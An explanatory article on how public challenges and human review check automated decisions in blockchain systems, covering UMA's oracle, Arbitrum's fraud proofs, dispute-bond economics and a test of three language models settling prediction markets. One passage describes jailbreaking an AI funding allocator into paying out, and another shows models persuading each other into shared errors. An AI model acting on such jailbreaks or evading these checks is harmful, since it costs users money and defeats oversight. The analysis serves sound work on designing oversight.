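# Public monitoring and human review as checks on automated decisions in decentralised systems

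## What is decided automatically, and what the two checks are

A decentralised system is one that many independent parties run under shared rules, with no operator able to decide alone. The best-known examples are public blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep in common, and the betting markets, lending services and voting bodies built on them. Software makes many of the decisions in these systems, such as paying out bets, moving money after a vote and changing the terms of loans, usually without a person approving each one. Users rely on two checks to catch its mistakes. Public monitoring means that the records are open and anyone may check a decision and object. Human review means that a doubtful decision goes to people to judge.

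### Systems without an operator

A company that runs a betting exchange can decide for itself what happened. After the Super Bowl of February 2026, it was unclear whether the rapper Cardi B had "performed" in the halftime show, because she had danced but perhaps not sung. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on public events, cited one of its own rules and settled the market at the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents for Yes and 74 for No. This method is quick but gives Kalshi a lot of discretion. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* quotes a complaint by the Attorney General of Massachusetts, who objected that the company writes a contract's rules and also determines the basis for settling it.

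Polymarket, the largest exchange of this kind, offered a similar bet, but it settles most bets through a procedure in which outsiders propose answers and other outsiders may object. Someone proposed Yes, someone else disputed it, and the traders were still waiting for a verdict when Fortune published its report.

Decentralised systems have no operator to make decisions, so the parties agree in advance on a program that decides for them. This program, called a smart contract, is stored on a blockchain and runs as written when its conditions are met. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a page of documentation for the Ethereum blockchain, uses computer scientist Nick Szabo's comparison with a vending machine, which takes money and a selection and delivers a snack without a vendor present. The page also warns that interactions with a smart contract are irreversible. A blockchain has no office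 that can reverse a mistaken payment, as a bank often can. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) draws a contrast with ordinary web services, noting that a wrong answer from a weather service does little harm, while a wrong transaction can mean permanent loss. A check that works only after the money has moved may therefore be useless.

Smart contracts and member votes control the money and rules of a DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation. The best-known early example, called The DAO, raised about $150 million in 2016. According to IEEE's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, a DAO's code carries out the result of a vote without a human intermediary. An article of the same name in the journal Internet Policy Review points out that it is less clear how far other forms of governance can overrule that code. The votes are usually token votes, in which the weight of each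 holder of a tradable token depends on how much they hold or have staked (locked up as a deposit).

Smart contracts cannot access data outside their own blockchain. An oracle is a mechanism that supplies them with facts about the world. Ethereum's page on *Oracles* gives an example in which Alice bets on who will become the next US president, and the contract cannot pay her until an oracle provides the election result.

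A bond is money that a person posts with a claim or an objection and loses if the claim or objection is judged wrong. Someone who reports that the Dodgers won a game might post a bond of $750. A challenge window is the time in which anyone may object before a decision becomes final, such as the two hours after that report. A timelock is a fixed delay between approving a decision and carrying it out. If a DAO with a two-day timelock votes on Monday to move its savings, the money cannot leave before Wednesday.

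Settling a prediction market is the automated decision with the fullest public record, but programs also carry out the results of votes. OpenZeppelin (2023), a firm that audits smart contracts, described a system that holds a DAO's proposal for a challenge window. The system deletes the proposal at once if anyone contests it; otherwise, anyone may trigger its execution after the window closes. Token holders who have no time to vote can delegate their votes to a person or a program. In services that lend out depositors' tokens against collateral, a program may change borrowing limits as prices move. Mistakes in such settings are expensive. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a misconfigured oracle that cost the Moonwell protocol $1.78 million.

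### Fixed code and AI agents

An automated agent is any software that makes or proposes decisions without a person approving each one. The term covers both ten-line scripts and large language models, which are very different to check.

Polymarket's short-term bets on cryptocurrency prices are a simple example of fixed code deciding an outcome. According to Polymarket's documentation, the code averages the price over a set period at the start of the bet and again at the end, then pays out "Up" if the second average is equal or higher. Anyone with the price data can repeat the calculation. These markets have no objection step because the same data always give the same result.

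That certainty extends only to the rule as written. In July 2026 CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) reported on a working paper about some 16,000 five-minute Bitcoin bets, which settled on the market price at the end of each window. The researchers found bursts of buying or selling on the exchange Binance in the last seconds before settlement, and estimated that about $1.28 million had passed from ordinary participants to more sophisticated traders. The contracts had paid out correctly by their own terms, so an objection that the code had misfired would have failed. The fault lay in the terms. The documentation now describes an average over a longer period, which is harder to move in a few seconds.

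AI agents fail differently. Algithami notes that a language model's output can vary between runs even on identical input, because the model samples from possible continuations. Every computer in the blockchain network then executes whatever transaction the agent submits in the same way. The record therefore shows exactly what the agent did but may not show why. If two honest watchers ask the same model the same question and get different answers, the difference alone does not show an error.

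Xia and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which each generation of automation, from rule-based scripts through machine-learning tools to language-model agents, can do more but is harder to verify. A rule-based bot can be formally proven to meet its specification, but a language model with 13 billion parameters cannot, at least with current proof systems. The person checking therefore has to review the model's decisions one at a time instead of verifying the program.

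It is easy to overstate how much AI agents already decide. In *Web3 × AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used data up to September 2026 and counted 979 traded tokens, worth $16 billion in total, from projects that combine Web3 and AI agents. They found agents at work in trading and security auditing, but judged agents in governance to be "largely a blueprint". Most measurements of the two checks therefore concern scripts and people, and applying them to AI agents relies on argument rather than direct evidence.

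### From an error to its correction

Polymarket settles a bet on a baseball game through an "optimistic" oracle run under a protocol called UMA, which treats an answer as true unless someone objects. The check therefore works only if someone objects when an answer is wrong. According to the documentation for Sui, another blockchain, a question like this needs such a design because no price feed reports whether a team won.

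After the game, a proposer names the winner and posts a bond, typically $750, which opens the two-hour challenge window. If nobody disputes the answer in that time, it is final, and each winning share pays $1 while each losing share pays nothing. Originally anyone could propose. Since September 2025 Polymarket has been able to restrict proposing in markets of its choice to approved addresses, though anyone can still dispute. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reported 177 approved addresses that November. According to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*, an address qualifies with at least five recent proposals and an accuracy above 95 per cent over six months. UMA reported that incorrect proposals fell by 59 per cent in the first month, though that compares one month with the one before. Polymarket Guide, a community handbook, cites a critic who said that most of the approved addresses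 were bots. UMA encourages proposers to automate, and it has also presented an AI system for the oracle, the "Optimistic Truth Bot".

Suppose the proposal names the wrong team. Four things must then happen.

1. Someone notices. This person or program is a watcher, and has two hours.
2. The watcher objects, by posting a matching bond. This is a dispute.
3. People judge. On Polymarket a first dispute only starts a fresh round of proposing; a second one sends the question to holders of the UMA token. Passing a decision from the automated path to human reviewers in this way is escalation.
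4. The verdict takes effect while it can still change the outcome.

Through public monitoring, people notice an error and object to it. Human reviewers then judge the objection and correct the error. If any of these four steps fails, the error stands. Suppose, for illustration, that each step worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All four would then work only about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴), so about a third of errors would remain even though each step looked reliable.

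The chain broke at its first step on July 5, 2025, when Polymarket's market paid out on the Los Angeles Dodgers, although the Houston Astros had beaten them 18–1 and every major sports outlet had reported the result. Polymarket Guide's *Astros vs. Dodgers* puts the losses at more than $217,000. UMA blamed a technical glitch and the lack of a dispute, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute*. The mistake was obvious even to non-experts, and the record was public throughout. But Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* lists only four places where a user could have learnt of the proposal: two chat servers, the oracle's own site, which mainly advanced users visit, and the rules section of the market's page, which most people overlook. These are useful only if somebody checks them during the two hours allowed for a dispute.

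The case is also relevant to a figure in UMA's documentation: the oracle settles 99.8 per cent of requests without escalating them. This measures how often the system avoids the delay and expense of escalation. It is not an accuracy rate, because it includes errors that nobody disputes.

Other bets become difficult at the judging stage. By June 2026, traders had put more than $345 million through a Polymarket bet on a permanent peace deal between the United States and Iran. The Next Web's *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (2026) reported that Pakistan's prime minister had announced an "immediate and permanent termination of military operations", but the details that followed described a 60-day interim arrangement. Someone proposed Yes as the outcome, and a dispute quickly followed. People were watching and the facts were public, but reasonable people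 read those facts differently.

A disputed question of this kind goes through one or two days of debate in a chat room and then a vote of about two days. Voters commit their choices in secret on the first day and reveal them on the second, and an outcome needs at least 65 per cent of all staked tokens. The whole process takes four to six days. Polymarket can wait that long because its contract holds the money until the question is settled, but a lending service under attack may lose its funds in minutes.

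A final verdict tends to stand even when it is plainly wrong. Polymarket Guide says that in the rare cases where a market resolves incorrectly, the resolution typically remains unchanged and Polymarket compensates the losers, as it did after the Astros game. That compensation came from a company with money and a reputation to protect, and a system with no operator would have had nobody to pay it.

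### Three places for a person

People can enter an automated process at different points, and what separates the arrangements is the result when everyone stays silent.

Under approval before action, a decision takes effect only if people approve it. A common form on Ethereum is the multi-signature account, which releases funds only when enough key-holders sign, say four out of seven. A mistaken transaction goes through only if the key-holders who sign it also miss the mistake, but they have to review every transaction, including the thousands that are in order.

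Under review on objection, a decision stands unless someone contests it, as on Polymarket. People review only the contested cases, so the system can handle many decisions, but it catches a wrong decision only if someone contests it.

Review that follows an alarm begins even later, after the system has acted and a monitoring program or an attentive user has noticed something odd. People then decide what to do, and if they do nothing, the action continues. Such review helps only if people can still intervene, for example through an emergency council, a small named group that can pause, freeze or reverse parts of a system.

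Designers often combine these arrangements. A DAO may require signatures for large payments, a challenge window for routine ones and an emergency council for attacks. The phrase "a human in the loop" covers all three, so readers can't tell from it alone which errors will be stopped.

### Four views

People who build and study these systems disagree about which protection should carry the weight. Four views are worth setting out at their strongest:

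- Anyone should be able to challenge a decision by posting a bond, because open records and a reward for being right will draw in people who find the errors.
- Software should settle the clear cases and pass doubtful ones to people, because some questions, such as what counts as a permanent peace, call for judgement.
- A small group should be able to stop the system, because an open procedure that takes days is useless while an attacker is emptying an account.
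- The code itself should limit how much any decision can move or change, and how fast, because a limit holds even when nobody is awake.

Those who favour open challenges are most concerned with whether anyone actually watches. How well human reviewers judge matters most to those who would send them the hard cases, since escalation is of little use if the reviewers are no better than the software. Capture, meaning control of the review body by parties who gain from a wrong verdict, threatens both token voters and emergency councils, though someone trying to buy control would approach each differently. Limits in the code depend least on these questions, but someone has to choose the limits, and someone must be able to change them when they turn out wrong.

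## The case for letting anyone challenge a decision

One way to check thousands of automated decisions is to let each stand by default and give anyone who finds a mistake a fixed time to object. Supporters argue that one honest watcher is enough, even if most participants are inattentive or dishonest.

The designers of different systems describe the idea in similar terms. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions outside Ethereum and reports the results back to it, claims a "single honest party" property: the network stays secure as long as one entity follows it and is willing to dispute a false claim. Its documentation compares a claim to a cheque, which the holder can cash at once but the other side can contest in court for a limited time. When Arbitrum announced BoLD, its current dispute procedure, it promised that one honest participant could win "against any number of adversaries".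 UMA tells its volunteer checkers that projects use its oracle on the understanding that "someone is always watching for the opportunity to dispute bad proposals". Dave, a dispute procedure that competes with BoLD, also depends on one honest participant. *Dave* (2024) states that a system that is safe when M of its N participants are honest should have an M of 1 and as large an N as possible.

Letting anyone challenge a decision can catch errors that a majority vote would miss. Suppose 20 people can see a false claim and each has a 20 per cent chance of noticing that it is false. If they look independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent. A majority vote of the same 20 people would nearly always fail, since only about four would know that anything was wrong. The advantage depends heavily on independence, because 20 watchers who run the same bot on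 the same data feed will all miss the same errors.

### Answers that stand unless disputed

UMA's optimistic oracle can supply any fact that people can check, not only the outcomes of bets. UMA's developer tutorial uses the question of whether the temperature in Manhattan went above 35°C on July 25, 2022. As on Polymarket, an answer posted with a bond becomes final unless someone disputes it in time with an equal bond. The smart contract that requests the answer sets the size and currency of the bond and the length of the dispute window. If UMA token holders vote on a dispute, the losing side forfeits its bond, and the winning side gets its own bond back plus part of the loser's.

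Developers can adjust both the bond and the challenge window. UMA explains that a higher bond makes a false proposal more expensive, but also ties up honest proposers' money and may be more than some would-be challengers can afford. A longer window gives watchers more time but keeps users waiting. UMA generally advises against windows shorter than two hours and suggests longer ones for insurance claims, where payouts are large, rare and hard to assess. Some projects shift the wait from users to someone better able to wait. On Across, a service for transferring tokens between blockchains, a middleman pays the user almost immediately, then waits out the challenge window in return for a fee.

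On Polymarket, a first dispute opens a new round of proposals. OpenZeppelin (2026) audited the contract that connects the exchange's second version to UMA's oracle and reported that the original dispute still goes to the token holders. However, their vote settles only the abandoned round, and the market follows the new one. A single objection can therefore stop a wrong answer from becoming final two hours after it is proposed, well before anyone has voted on it.

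The same audit shows that a system can let anyone dispute a decision and still be quite closed in other ways. Named operators run the connecting contract, and they can change the bond, the window and the list of approved proposers for individual requests. OpenZeppelin assumed in its review that all of them act honestly.

### What a dispute pays

The bond is supposed to attract watchers as well as deter liars, so it matters how much a successful disputer earns. Let B be the bond, G the part of the loser's bond that the winner receives, and p the disputer's estimate of her chance of winning. On average, disputing pays if

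p × G > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p > B / (B + G).

If the winner of a dispute receives half the loser's bond, a challenger breaks even when her chance of winning is two-thirds, whatever the size of the bond. With a $750 bond, she would gain $375 or lose $750. One page of Polymarket's documentation describes this half-bond payout.

The actual terms appear to be worse. Version 3 of UMA's oracle gives the winner half the loser's bond, as in the calculation above. Version 2, on which Polymarket's oracle is based, first deducts a fixed fee and then gives the winner half of what remains. UMA lists the fee as $250 for bonds in USDC, a token worth one dollar. A $750 bond therefore leaves $500 to divide, and the winner gets $250. Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?* gives the same figure. The threshold is then 750 / (750 + 250), or 75 per cent.

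Polymarket now takes its bonds in another dollar token, pUSD, so the 75 per cent assumes that UMA charges the same fee on it. Because the fee is fixed, it weighs most heavily on small bonds:

| Bond | Gain from winning | Loss from losing | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $0 | $250 | 100% |
| $750 | $250 | $750 | 75% |
| $5,000 | $2,375 | $5,000 | 67.8% |
| $10,000 | $4,875 | $10,000 | 67.2% |

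A disputer can never profit if the bond only equals the fee, so UMA advises developers to set a higher one. Rewards and the disputer's time slightly change the chance of winning she needs to break even. Proposals usually carry a $5 reward, and if she collected that too, she would need a 74.6 per cent chance. If arguing her case took $20 worth of her time, she would need a 77 per cent chance without the reward.

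Giving the winner of an UMA dispute the loser's whole bond would make disputing more attractive, but it would also let a dishonest proposer avoid any loss. If he expected an objection, he could dispute his own proposal first and win back his own money. Under version 3, a proposer who tries this with a $10,000 bond puts up $20,000 in total and gets $15,000 back, so he still loses $5,000.

Here, p is the chance that the voters will find the proposal wrong, which can be a good deal lower than the chance that it is wrong. Suppose a watcher is 80 per cent sure that a proposal is false, and that voters decide such questions correctly 80 per cent of the time. She wins if she and the voters are both right or both wrong, which happens 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the threshold for challenging is 75 per cent, she should keep quiet even though the proposal is probably false, so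 unreliable voters also discourage people from bringing challenges.

The calculation is different for a trader with money in the market. Suppose she holds 1,000 shares that will pay $1 each if the dispute succeeds and nothing otherwise, and nobody else is going to object. Winning is now worth $1,250 to her, so disputing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 37.5 per cent. Losing traders are therefore the most likely people to object, and they will do so on much weaker grounds than a neutral watcher would. This helps to catch errors, but it also leads to disputes over correct answers.

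Bounties can also reward objections based on a technicality. CryptoSlate reported on a trader who proposed answers for 40 contracts on a NASCAR race one minute after the finish, posting a $750 bond on each. The answers were accurate, but ninety minutes later other users disputed all 40 because the trader had not waited for the post-race inspection. Polymarket takes the bond of anyone who proposes too early, so the trader had $30,000 at risk over a market of about $10,000. The challengers stood to collect $250 a contract, or about $10,000 between them. Disputes are still uncommon. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals.

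### Fraud proofs

Arbitrum is an optimistic rollup, a type of network that executes transactions outside Ethereum and posts the results there. This is cheaper than having every computer on Ethereum repeat the work. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three leading optimistic rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, held over $30 billion in February 2025. Ethereum cannot verify a posted result by itself, but it can provide a neutral way to settle a dispute between two parties about that result. The dispute has four stages.

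1. A validator, meaning a participant who runs the rollup's software and vouches for its results, posts a claim about the new state of all accounts, together with a deposit. On Arbitrum this happens about once an hour.
2. For about a week, anyone entitled to challenge may post a competing claim and a deposit. If nobody does, the claim becomes final.
3. If somebody does, the two sides narrow down their disagreement. In the simplest version, each states what the result was halfway through the computation. If they agree about the halfway point, the error lies in the second half, and otherwise it lies in the first. They then divide that half in the same way. Forty rounds are enough to reduce a trillion steps to one.
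4. A contract on Ethereum executes the single remaining step and declares a winner. The losing side forfeits its deposit.

Challenging a decision can be demanding work. According to *Lazy Contracts* (2023), an Arbitrum challenger must identify the exact instruction that went wrong, not just report a bad transaction. But she does not have to persuade anyone. The same transactions always produce the same result, so a person who runs the software knows whether a claim is false before putting money behind an objection. Her p in the earlier calculation is therefore close to 1.

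Arbitrum used to let only approved parties challenge a decision, because under its older procedure a malicious validator could delay withdrawals for as long as he was willing to keep losing deposits. BoLD, which went live on February 12, 2025, caps the delay. Arbitrum's *A gentle introduction* puts the cap at just under 15 days, made up of one period of about 6.4 days for raising disputes, another for resolving them and two days of grace. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* adds that the correct result does not belong to whoever posted the deposit, so any number of honest parties can defend the same claim.

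*One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two largest optimistic rollups, Base and Arbitrum, now let anyone act as a validator, though on Arbitrum this requires locking up at least 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD*, Arbitrum One is the only chain owned by the Arbitrum DAO that has this open procedure. Arbitrum does not endorse open challenges for other chains that use its software with different settings, because strangers could flood them with spam and attacks.

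Much less has been documented about how often anyone has used these procedures against a false claim than about how they work. A low number would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the threat of a challenge deters cheats or that nobody has yet made a serious attempt to cheat. In either case the watchers have a problem, because they earn nothing for checking correct claims, as Anchuri and colleagues observe.

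### Votes that carry themselves out

UMA applied the same principle to DAOs in a product called oSnap. Many DAOs vote on Snapshot, a website that records votes without a blockchain transaction for each one. A vote there cannot move money by itself. Normally the DAO's key-holders read the result and sign the payment, so members have to trust them to respect the vote. With oSnap, someone requested the payment, posted a bond and linked the request to the vote. If nobody disputed the request before the window closed, the payment could go ahead without the key-holders' signatures.

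A watcher had to compare the request with the DAO's rules, and much of this was arithmetic. For a vote to be valid, UMA required total turnout, including abstentions, to reach the DAO's quorum, and votes in favour to exceed half of that total. Suppose the quorum is 1,000 votes, and 500 people vote for a grant, 300 vote against it and 250 abstain. The turnout of 1,050 meets the quorum and supporters outnumber opponents, but the grant fails because 500 is less than half of 1,050. A watcher should dispute any request to pay it.

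A disputed payment could not go ahead even if UMA's voters later found that it was valid. This makes sense for a treasury, where a delayed payment usually does less harm than a stolen one, but it means that anyone willing to risk a bond could block a legitimate payment, at least for a while. A prediction market can't use the same rule because it eventually has to pay one side or the other.

UMA ended support for oSnap on December 15, 2025, after which oSnap could no longer execute payments from DAO treasuries. UMA told the DAOs to make sure their key-holders were ready to sign transactions again. Key-holders therefore went back to approving payments in advance, whereas under oSnap payments were reviewed only if someone objected.

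### What one honest watcher needs

According to *Looking for Attention* (2025), a system that lets anyone challenge a decision depends on at least one validator who is not just honest but also diligent, sufficiently motivated and ready to start a dispute. Even that validator can fail for lack of data, money, time, access to the blockchain or a competent judge.

A challenger needs the data behind a decision, because she cannot recompute a rollup's posted result without the transactions that led to it. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) proposes a separate challenge that forces the operator to publish the missing transactions on the main blockchain. This can be expensive, so the paper also offers a cheaper exchange, but it gives no guarantee if the operators stay silent.

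A challenger also needs money. The same paper says a single honest agent can stop a bad batch, provided that the agent has "enough tokens to participate", and the Arbitrum Foundation's guarantee likewise covers only an honest party that has not run out of resources. An attacker may try to exhaust those resources. *Optimistic and Validity Rollups* (2022), which compares Optimism with a different type of network, describes an attack in which someone publishes more claims than the challengers can verify. Deposits make this attack expensive, but they also make it more expensive for honest challengers to take part.

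Anyone could object under some of UMA's older financial contracts, but the contracts were safe only if somebody paid for the checking. UMA no longer supports these contracts, and it warns in a notice that users could lose everything held in them unless well-funded bots check them continually. Risk Labs, the foundation that established UMA, adds that it does not run bots for these contracts and will not do so.

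Her objection must then reach the blockchain. Ethereum adds a block of transactions about every twelve seconds, and whoever assembles a block chooses what goes into it. An attacker can therefore bribe the assemblers to leave the challenger's moves out. Berger and colleagues model this as a bidding game. The challenger has a budget of D and must get N moves into a window of T blocks. In each block she offers a fee, and the attacker, who can see it, decides whether to match it and keep her out. She does best by dividing her budget into N equal bids. The attacker must then pay D/N in all but N − 1 of the blocks, so he can win only if his budget A satisfies

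A ≥ D × (T − N + 1) / N.

For Arbitrum, they assumed a week of about 50,000 blocks and a maximum of 60 moves, which means the attacker has to spend about 832 times the challenger's budget. They also assumed that a successful attacker could steal everything on the rollup, about $10 billion, and would spend up to that amount. On these figures the challenger needs about $12 million, or $5.6 million once the model includes the roughly 2 per cent of assemblers who follow Ethereum's default rules and are much harder to outbid. The model is deliberately pessimistic, and few challengers would ever face such an attack, but a lone honest watcher would need millions of dollars to withstand one.

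The formula also shows that the challenger needs more money when the window is shorter. If Arbitrum cut its window from a week to one day, she would need about $84 million, and with two hours she would need about $1.1 billion. UMA's oracle can use a two-hour window partly because a dispute there takes one transaction instead of up to 60. On a chain with Ethereum's block time, a challenger with about $17,000 for fees could outlast an attacker with $10 million.

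Arbitrum's seven days are meant to guard against a different risk, that an attacker might gain control of Ethereum itself. Arbitrum describes a week as the longest such an attacker could delay transactions before Ethereum's users intervened, an estimate it credits to Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

A challenge window that is long enough to defeat bribery may still be too short for people to notice a mistake. Nobody disputed the wrong answer on the Astros game within two hours, which UMA considers "usually plenty of time" to recognise a bad proposal. A window can also end up shorter than the minimum. In its 2026 audit, OpenZeppelin found that if UMA raised the minimum, a shorter window that an operator had already set for a particular request would stay in force. UMA's developers left the code unchanged and said they would review such settings by hand.

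Finally, a correct objection helps only if the judge decides correctly. In a fraud proof the judge is a program, and the main risk is a bug in it. *AIP*, the proposal to adopt BoLD, describes the two-day grace period at the end of a dispute as time for Arbitrum's Security Council, which handles emergencies, to intervene if the contracts that check the last step have a severe fault. Arbitrum's designers evidently wanted people to have a chance to stop even a mathematical verdict before it takes effect.

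A contract cannot check facts about the world by repeating a computation. It can add up the votes on a grant, but it cannot work out from the blockchain whether a ceasefire is permanent. Some questions have no good answer, such as "Was the weather nice on January 6th, 2022?", an example in UMA's guide for checkers that voters should settle as unknown. A watcher can disprove a false claim on a rollup by computation, but to win a dispute on UMA's oracle she has to convince the token holders.

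## The case for sending doubtful decisions to people

Supporters of escalation want software to settle routine cases and people to settle hard ones. Deciding whether a ceasefire is permanent, for example, takes someone who can weigh conflicting reports, and people who do this well are slow and expensive. A betting exchange that consulted them about every baseball score would pay its customers late for little benefit. Supporters argue that reviewers have limited attention. A reviewer with two cases a day can check sources and hear arguments, but one with two thousand will probably end up approving whatever the software outputs.

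Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin supports this view in a 2025 essay, *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. In one arrangement he favours, a jury closely examines a small sample of questions, while competing AI models answer all of them. The models that best match the jury on the sample get the most weight on the rest, so the jury's judgement also influences the answers to questions it never sees.

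Buterin objects to giving an AI the final say. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* quotes his September 2025 warning that if an AI hands out funding, people will send it a jailbreak plus "gimme all the money". A jailbreak, which is text that gets a model to ignore its instructions, is a particular danger here because every grant applicant writes part of what the model reads. Applicants might fool a human committee too, but they can't privately test many phrasings on it first.

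Buterin later applied the same thinking to voting in DAOs. According to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, he considers "AI becomes the government" dystopian and sees limited human attention as the main weakness of DAOs. He proposes a personal agent that infers its owner's views from her writing and votes on her behalf. It asks her only if it is unsure how she would vote and the matter is important.

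The NEAR Foundation, which supports another blockchain, has similar plans for AI delegates that learn a member's preferences and vote on her behalf, while people still make the most important decisions. Such delegates would raise turnout, but even full turnout would no longer show that anyone had considered the proposal, because a member's agent would vote even if she never checked it.

### When a review is worth its cost

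Buterin's two conditions, doubt and importance, also appear in a much older rule. In the 1950s the engineer C. K. Chow studied when machines that read printed characters should leave a character unidentified. Under Chow's rule, a machine should do this when the expected loss from a mistake is greater than the loss from leaving the character unidentified.

For an automated payment, let e be the chance that the software is wrong, L the loss if it is, and C the cost of a human review, including the delay. If reviewers never make mistakes, the software should act alone when

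e × L < C, or equivalently e < C / L.

Suppose a review costs $500. If a wrong payment would lose $10,000, the software should act alone only when its chance of error is below 5 per cent. For a payment of $100,000 the limit falls to 0.5 per cent, and for a payment of $400 a review is never worthwhile.

Real reviewers do make mistakes. If r is their chance of error on the same case, the condition becomes

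(e − r) × L < C.

Escalating even a very doubtful case can waste money if reviewers are almost as likely as the software to get it wrong. If the software has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about a $10,000 payment and the reviewers have a 28 per cent chance, a review saves only $200 on average and costs $500. Escalation makes sense for cases that are hard for software but easier for people, and those are only some of the hard cases.

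The rule also assumes that the same party suffers the losses from wrong decisions and spends the time on review. This is roughly true in a company. In a decentralised system, traders lose money if a payout is wrong, while token holders spend their time on the review, so the people who set the threshold may not be the ones harmed by a bad choice.

### Signs of doubt

Nobody knows e for a particular case in advance, so a system needs some visible sign that a decision is doubtful. The obvious one is the model's own confidence, which takes almost no extra computation because the model can report it along with the answer. But it is also the sign an attacker can most easily control, since a jailbreak that changes a model's answer can also make the model report certainty.

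Another approach is to ask several models the same question separately and send the decision to a person if their answers disagree. This costs more to run, but an attacker then has to get the same wrong answer from every model. It fails when the models share a blind spot or rely on the same faulty source.

A smart contract can read the amount at stake directly, and clever wording can't change it, but the amount doesn't show whether the software is right. Someone can evade a limit on single payments by splitting a large payment into many small ones, unless the rule adds them together. Such a limit also sends human reviewers many decisions that involve large sums but are easy, such as who won the Super Bowl.

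Outsiders who object to a decision can supply information that the software never had. This only works if someone is watching, and nobody objected to the wrong answer on the Astros game.

Since these signs fail for different reasons, a designer can escalate a case when any one of them appears. This causes more false alarms, which use up the human attention that selective escalation was meant to save.

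### A test on 1,189 questions

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, measured how well confidence and disagreement work on 1,189 yes-or-no questions that Kalshi had settled after May 1, 2025, treating Kalshi's verdicts as correct. For each question, three language models (GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) received the same packet of up to ten web sources. Each model gave an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1 without seeing the others' work.

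Combining the three models hardly improved accuracy. The best single model got 82.42 per cent right, a majority vote 82.93 per cent, and a vote weighted by confidence 83.43 per cent. Comparing the models' answers was more useful for identifying doubtful decisions. When all three agreed, they were right 88 per cent of the time, but when they split two to one, the majority was right only 58 per cent of the time.

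Kota then divided the questions at the median confidence, 0.91. His figures make it possible to compare four policies, with the majority vote deciding whatever stays automatic:

| Policy | Settled automatically | Errors among these | Sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate nothing | 1,189 | 203 | 0 |
| Escalate split votes | 978 | 114 | 211 |
| Escalate low confidence | 609 | 32 | 580 |
| Escalate either | 563 | 12 | 626 |

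The strictest policy settles 47 per cent of the questions with 97.87 per cent accuracy. The majority vote would have got 191 of the 626 escalated questions (about 30 per cent) wrong, so the two signs together identify most of its errors. The policy also sends people 435 questions that the majority vote would have answered correctly.

High confidence is a poor guide to accuracy when the models disagree. They disagreed on 46 questions where their average confidence was at least 0.91. The majority answer was right on only 26 of these, or 57 per cent, far below the 91 per cent or more expected if confidence is read as the probability of being right.

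A designer can use Chow's rule to choose among the four policies. The chance of error was about 2 per cent for confident, unanimous answers, 25 per cent for unanimous answers with low confidence and 42 per cent for split votes. At these rates, if a mistake costs $10,000 and reviewers are reliable, the strictest policy is the best of the four for any review cost between about $210 and $2,460, so the designer doesn't need a precise estimate of that cost.

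If each review costs $500, the strictest policy would cost $433,000, including both the reviews and the 12 remaining errors. Reviewing every question would cost $594,500, and reviewing none would cost about $2 million in errors. These totals assume that reviewers make no mistakes. If reviewers got more than about a quarter of the 626 questions wrong, sending those questions to people would cost more than reviewing none.

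An operator who wants to automate more should look at accuracy on the additional cases, not the overall average. Kota also ranked the questions by agreement and confidence together. Settling the top half gave 97.47 per cent accuracy, and settling the top three-quarters gave 90.12 per cent, but accuracy on the added quarter alone was only about 75 per cent.

#### Mistakes that all the models share

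More than half of the errors, 114 of 203, came on questions where all three models agreed. If the models had made their mistakes independently, all three would have been wrong on about seven questions. Kota found that when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77 per cent of the time.

One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but all three models answered No. None of the ten sources in their packet mentioned him, although several listed other hosts. A fourth model given the same packet would probably have answered No too, but anyone who watched the episode could have corrected them. A system with internal checks therefore still needs objections from outside.

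Buterin's random sampling could also find such mistakes, but slowly. A jury that checked 5 per cent of the 563 automatically settled questions would look at 28 of them and find 0.6 errors on average. Over time the operator would learn how often the software is wrong, but most of the people whose bets the software had settled wrongly would not be helped.

Kota also tested a version in which the models read one another's reasoning and could revise their answers, but its accuracy was only 76 per cent. He attributes this to confident but mistaken models persuading the others to abandon correct answers. His counts only weakly support this, because 45 revisions turned a right answer into a wrong one and 43 did the reverse. Even before any debate, the answers on which the models agreed were right only 80 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent in the version without debate. Most of the loss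 must have another cause, which is unclear.

In the debate, the models first disagreed and then came to agree on 58 questions, and the agreed answer was right only 57 per cent of the time. A system that treats agreement as a sign that a decision need not be escalated should therefore record the models' answers before they see one another's.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Kota set the confidence cut-off on the same questions he used to test it, which makes the result look a little better than it is, and the 1,189 questions came from only 703 separate markets. Even if every question were independent, twelve errors in 563 cases would be compatible with a true error rate between about 1 and 4 per cent. Kota also identifies one of the models as GPT-5 nano in the text but as GPT-4o in the tables. All three models were small or old by late 2026. Stronger ones would probably make fewer mistakes,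 but not necessarily fewer shared ones, so an operator who switches models would have to measure the shared mistakes again.

### UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot

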